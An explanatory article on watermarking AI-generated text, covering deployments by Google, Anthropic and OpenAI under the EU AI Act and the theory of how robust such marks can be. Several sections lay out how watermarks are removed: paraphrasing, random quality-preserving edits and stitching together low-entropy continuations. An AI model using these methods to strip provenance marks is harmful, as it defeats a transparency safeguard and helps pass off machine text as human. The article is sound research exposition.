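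Google DeepMind tested the watermark by serving marked text to a portion of Gemini's live traffic. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount between marked and unmarked answers, and people who compared the two side by side saw no difference in quality. This is better evidence about ordinary use than a benchmark, although it cannot rule out an effect too small for such ratings to detect.

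Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text, saying this was to comply with the EU AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated content so that machines can recognise it. The requirement took effect on 2 August, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that companies had until 2 December to make older models comply. Anthropic also signed the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to meeting the requirement.

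Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. For some older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. A positive result shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point, perhaps by translating or heavily editing something a person wrote.

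Both watermarks descend from Aaronson's design, not from the green list, and neither contains a digital signature that outsiders could verify.

### OpenAI's change of course

Hendrik Kirchner, Aaronson's colleague at OpenAI, implemented and tested Aaronson's scheme there, but the company's leaders decided against using it. Aaronson says their main worry was that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor that did not mark its text. Legally requiring every provider in a market to mark its text removes much of that risk.

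On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that API customers could turn it on immediately and that OpenAI would begin marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks. API customers outside the EU therefore get marked text only if they ask for it.

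Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, explains the method with a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over keys is still 50%. A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy. With any one key, the 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the watermark uses 0.12 bits. textGrain limits this loss. Aaronson's rule would use the whole bit, because his key determines the word completely. Like his rule, textGrain preserves the model's probabilities on average, but it is less clearly descended from his work than Google's and Anthropic's watermarks are.

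In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector found about 95% of watermarked 400-token passages and 80% of 200-token ones, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them, so a positive result would be poor grounds for punishing a student.

### Who can run the detectors

In August, Aaronson expected anyone to be able to check for Claude's watermark. In early December, Anthropic still offered detection only as a private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups could apply, as could some companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI likewise limits its detector to approved researchers and organisations, and Aaronson says Google heavily restricted access to its own. On 2 December,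 Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

A European Commission (2026) study compared ways to mark text using criteria that included how easily people can verify a mark and how hard it is to forge. With a single secret key, improving one tends to worsen the other. For files such as images, Anthropic avoids this problem by attaching a signed label to the file's metadata, and anyone can verify the label with a free online tool. The label uses none of the content's entropy, but taking a screenshot removes it.

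## How much editing can a watermark provably survive?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that, under the hard version of the green list, a 1,000-token text stays detectable after someone who knows the lists makes 200 edits. The soft rule gives less protection because the text starts with fewer green tokens. In their main experiment, about 160 of 200 tokens were green and detection required 129. If each edit turned two tokens red, 16 edits, or 8% of the text, would bring the count below the threshold.

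An editor who does not know the lists has to change more. A token keeps its colour if neither it nor its predecessor changes. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, 81% keep their colour (0.9 × 0.9), and on average half of the rest are green. The number of green tokens then falls from 160 to about 149, and z is still 6.9. If someone replaces 30%, only 49% keep their colour, which leaves about 129 green tokens, right at the threshold.

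A test in the 2023 paper fits this estimate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a smaller language model replace words in 500 watermarked texts. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random human one. Replacing up to 10% of the words lowered the AUC by only 0.01. Replacing up to 30% badly weakened the watermark but also tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is according to a language model.

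That loss of quality reflects the tools available in 2023. The replacement model was about a third of the size of the 1.3-billion-parameter model that wrote the text, and it replaced words one at a time. Current models can rewrite whole passages fluently. According to Rijo's 2026 report on OpenAI's textGrain, the detection rate was 17% after 25% of the words had changed, and a thorough paraphrase changes far more than 25% of the words.

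### Why undetectability does not help

Christ, Gunn and Zamir guarantee detection only if the text still contains an unbroken stretch of the model's output with enough empirical entropy. The guarantee holds even if an editor changes everything outside that stretch, but not if the edits are spread out so that no such stretch remains.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) uses a simplified scheme to explain why. A pseudorandom function computes each bit from a window of the ℓ bits before it, and the detector checks how often this relation holds. A change to any of the ℓ + 1 bits involved can break the relation, so the scheme tolerates only error rates well below 1/ℓ. A shorter window would let the scheme tolerate more errors, but windows start to repeat after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) responses, and an outsider can then notice the correlations.

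With ℓ = 128 and 5% of the bits changed, only about one relation in 750 has all its bits intact. Even if every relation held in the original, the detector would need about 9 million bits for a signal of four standard deviations.

### Pseudorandom codes

The redundancy in an error-correcting code normally forms a visible pattern. The codewords of a pseudorandom code look random to anyone without the key, but a detector with the key can recognise them even after errors. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) defines such codes for any vocabulary of symbols, while Christ and Gunn's codes use bits.

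To watermark a response, the program treats the text as a string of bits and generates fresh codewords to guide it. Suppose the model's probability of a 1 is p and the codeword's bit is x:

- If p is at most 0.5, the program writes a 1 with probability 2px.
- If p is above 0.5, it writes a 1 with probability 1 − 2(1 − p)(1 − x).

For p = 0.7, the program always writes a 1 when x is 1, and writes a 1 with probability 0.4 when x is 0. Since x looks like a fair coin toss, the overall probability of a 1 is still 0.7. The text matches the codeword 80% of the time at such a step, compared with 100% when p = 0.5 and 51% when p = 0.99.

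The text is therefore a copy of the codeword with errors, and editing adds more. If the model's preferences flip 20% of the bits and random edits flip 10%, then 26% are wrong rather than 30%, because some edits undo earlier errors. A code that tolerates 26% errors will still reveal the watermark.

This tolerance carries over to tokens. A scheme can assign each token in the vocabulary one random bit. Replacing a token then changes its bit about half the time, so replacing 20% of the tokens flips about 10% of the bits.

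Christ and Gunn build their code from parity checks. The secret key lists many small sets of positions, and the bits in each set of an error-free codeword add up to an even number. The encoder adds some random errors and a fixed mask, which stops a special text such as a string of zeros from passing every check. The detector removes the mask and counts how many checks pass. In ordinary text, about half do. If a fraction e of the bits is wrong, a check on t bits passes with probability

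1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2

With e = 0.26 and t = 4, this is 52.7%. Over 10,000 checks, the surplus is about 265, or 5.3 standard deviations. But in a codeword of 10,000 bits, an outsider looking for the checks would have only about 4 × 10^14 sets of four positions to try, which is few by cryptographic standards. Larger sets are harder to find but also more sensitive to errors. Christ and Gunn make t proportional to the logarithm of the codeword's length, which is about as large as it can be if the code is to tolerate a constant error rate.

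With long enough codewords, the scheme can survive random changes to any fixed share of the bits below one half, provided the text has enough entropy. To handle deletions, Christ and Gunn encode each codeword bit as the majority value of a block of otherwise random bits. Random deletions shorten all the blocks by similar proportions, so the detector can still divide the text in roughly the right places. This works for any fixed deletion rate below 100%, but the text must have few repeated words and the deletions must be random, whereas real editors choose which words to cut.

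### How secure the codes are

Christ and Gunn's proof that the codewords look random relies on the Learning Parity with Noise assumption. Under this assumption, the answers to random parity questions about a secret string look random if a fixed share of them are wrong. The proof needs either a strong version, in which even some attacks taking more than polynomial time fail, or the ordinary version plus a second assumption, planted XOR. Planted XOR is the assumption that nobody can efficiently detect a sparse parity relation hidden in otherwise random data.

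An earlier version of Christ and Gunn's paper used the planted XOR assumption with parameters for which it was false, as an anonymous reviewer pointed out. They changed the parameters and kept all their results. More recently, *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) presented attacks on this family of codes, estimated how much computation they require for specific parameters, and tested them against actual watermarking schemes. Such attacks can show that particular key and codeword sizes are insecure without refuting the underlying assumptions, which concern how the difficulty of an attack grows with size.

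*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains why a watermark that is both undetectable and robust needs a pseudorandom code. If a model outputs a string of random bits, an undetectable watermark must make it produce strings that still look random, and a robust detector must recognise those strings after errors. Strings with both properties are the codewords of a pseudorandom code.

### Insertions and deletions

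The scheme in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) ignores the order of the tokens, because insertions and deletions shift all the later text. A secret mapping assigns each token to a position in a binary codeword. The detector reads a 1 at every position that some token in the text maps to and a 0 everywhere else. Inserting or deleting a token changes at most one bit, and replacing a token changes at most two. The watermarking program uses about 0.69n tokens for a codeword of n bits, because that many random choices hit about half the positions and a random string is about half 1s.

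The underlying binary code relies on the assumption that local weak pseudorandom functions exist. The outputs of these functions look random when the inputs are random, even though each output depends on only about log n of the n input bits. Because each output uses so few bits, many outputs remain correct after an edit. Golowich and Moitra consider this assumption weaker than Christ and Gunn's, although nobody has formally proved that it is. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) also describes it as weaker for codes with a secret key.

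The resulting watermark is undetectable and survives edits chosen by an adversary. The number of edits it survives depends on the text's entropy rate, which is its entropy as a fraction of the maximum possible for that vocabulary. If the rate is of order α, the watermark survives edits to a fraction of order α² of the tokens, so halving the rate cuts the number of edits it can survive to about a quarter.

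The constants make this guarantee very weak for ordinary text. The proof requires an entropy rate of at least 6α and an edit rate below α²/24. GPT-4's vocabulary allows at most 16.6 bits of entropy per token, so text with 2 bits per token has an entropy rate of 12%, and α can be at most 0.02. At that α, the guarantee covers at most about one edit in 60,000 tokens.

The theorem also requires a vocabulary far larger than any real one. The average entropy rate cannot exceed 100%, so α is at most 1/6, and the formula then requires a vocabulary of more than 10^20 tokens. Golowich and Moitra suggest grouping consecutive tokens into larger units, but if the groups have a fixed size, one inserted token would shift the boundaries of every later group.

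The guarantees compare as follows:

| Scheme | Edits it provably survives | Condition on the text | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | Any edits outside one unbroken stretch | The stretch has enough entropy | One-way functions exist |
| Shared random sequence | A fixed share of substitutions, but a shrinking share if insertions and deletions are allowed | Enough entropy | None |
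| Christ and Gunn | A fixed share of random substitutions and deletions | Enough entropy; few repeated words if there are deletions | Learning Parity with Noise, in a strong form or with planted XOR |
| Golowich and Moitra | A share of order α² of any substitutions, insertions and deletions | Entropy rate of order α and a very large vocabulary | Local weak pseudorandom functions exist |

All of these except the shared random sequence are undetectable.

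### Users who send many prompts

These proofs concern one text produced in response to one prompt. Real users revise their prompts after reading the answers and combine passages from several responses. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) define robustness for this situation and prove that Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme is robust in this sense. They conjecture that the schemes of Christ and Gunn and of Golowich and Moitra are too. In an earlier version of the paper, they claimed that, for certain schemes, robustness for one prompt implies robustness for many, but they withdrew that claim.

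An attacker who collects many responses also sees many codewords, and may learn something about which edits do the most damage. The codes in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* stay robust against such an attacker, some even if the attacker can also query the detector.

Cohen and colleagues also extend watermarks to identify which user requested a text, which takes much more text than detection alone. Distinguishing 180 million users requires 28 bits, and the number of blocks of model output that must survive grows with the number of bits times the security parameter λ, a product of 3,584 when λ = 128. Their scheme can still detect the watermark in a shorter passage without identifying the user.

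### Paraphrase and the impossibility theorem

Edit distance is a poor measure of paraphrase. Adding "not" to a sentence is a single edit but can reverse its meaning, while "Heavy snow made the train late" and "A blizzard delayed our rail service" have nearly the same meaning and no words in common. A guarantee that holds only up to a fixed number of changed tokens therefore gives no protection against a thorough rewrite. Partial rewrites are easier to detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a few lightly edited sentences can be enough to reveal the watermark in a long essay.

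Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, observe that an attacker may not even need to preserve the meaning. A student who wants an essay without a watermark can use any essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark "strong" if no efficient attacker can remove it without a significant loss of quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

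1. **Judging quality:** The attacker can tell whether a response to the prompt is at least as good as the original.
2. **Making small changes:** The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A series of such changes can lead from any good response to any other, passing only through good responses.

After enough of these changes, the starting text has almost no influence on the result, just as a deck's original order hardly matters after thorough shuffling. The final text is close to a random draw from the good responses. Some responses may be likelier than others, but their probabilities don't depend on the watermarking key, so a sound detector will rarely flag the text.

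If the false-positive rate is ε, the attacker can succeed with probability close to 1 − ε. The simplest version of the theorem proves about half of that, or 45% for a false-positive rate of 10%, because it makes the second assumption only for responses above a certain quality. Extending the assumption to lower-quality responses raises the proven probability to close to 90%.

The attacker never uses the key or the detector, so keeping them secret does not prevent the attack. Publishing the detector would only give the attacker more information. Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows as many edits as the attacker needs, so it is compatible with Golowich and Moitra's, which limits the number of edits.

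They tested the idea on 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B, an open model. The attack lowered the green list's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores favour the original. The average was −0.09, but it covers only texts from which the attack removed the watermark, so it may understate the damage in harder cases. The attack did not need a model that writes as well as Llama. The model that made the changes was much weaker, and when it wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 preferred Llama's version every time.

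Christ, Gunn and Zamir also prove that no undetectable watermark is completely unremovable, but their theorem assumes a different kind of access, in which the user can repeatedly make the model continue any chosen text as if the model had written it. An undetectable scheme has to leave very short, low-entropy responses essentially unchanged, so the user can build a long unwatermarked text from many such responses. Cohen and colleagues note that most popular language models can continue text in this way, but a company doesn't have to give its customers that control.

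### What the theorems leave open

Zhang and colleagues' theorem expresses the attacker's work in terms of the number of changes needed to erase the influence of the starting text, but it does not estimate that number for real essays. Two good essays may argue for different conclusions, and every series of small changes that turns one into the other may pass through incoherent drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply that watermarking itself requires many good responses to choose from. If a prompt had only one good answer, the attack would fail, but the developer couldn't watermark that answer either. This shows that good alternatives must exist, but not that an attacker can reach them quickly through small edits.

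The first assumption will probably become easier to satisfy as models improve. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a response is usually no harder than writing one, so better models should also be better judges. Better models can also follow more detailed instructions, so in principle a user could add so many arbitrary conditions to a prompt that only one good response remained, leaving the model no choice of responses in which to hide a watermark.

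Many people who use AI text will not go to this trouble. Golowich and Moitra see robust watermarks as a way to detect text from "honest" editors, who only want to improve the writing, and "lazy" ones, such as a student with an essay due in an hour. A determined attacker could use a model without a watermark. Zhang and colleagues also think that weaker watermarks can help keep AI text out of training data and make casual cheating less convenient.

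A watermark might survive more editing if it depended on meaning. A program could choose each green list from a numerical summary of the preceding text's meaning, so that replacing a word with a synonym would leave the later lists mostly unchanged. But the summary would come from a trained model, and nobody can prove that it will stay the same under every faithful paraphrase. Christ, Gunn and Zamir similarly note that earlier schemes, which used a model to rewrite text with a hidden mark, had no formal guarantees. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also applies to semantic watermarks, because an attacker can change the meaning as long as the quality stays the same.
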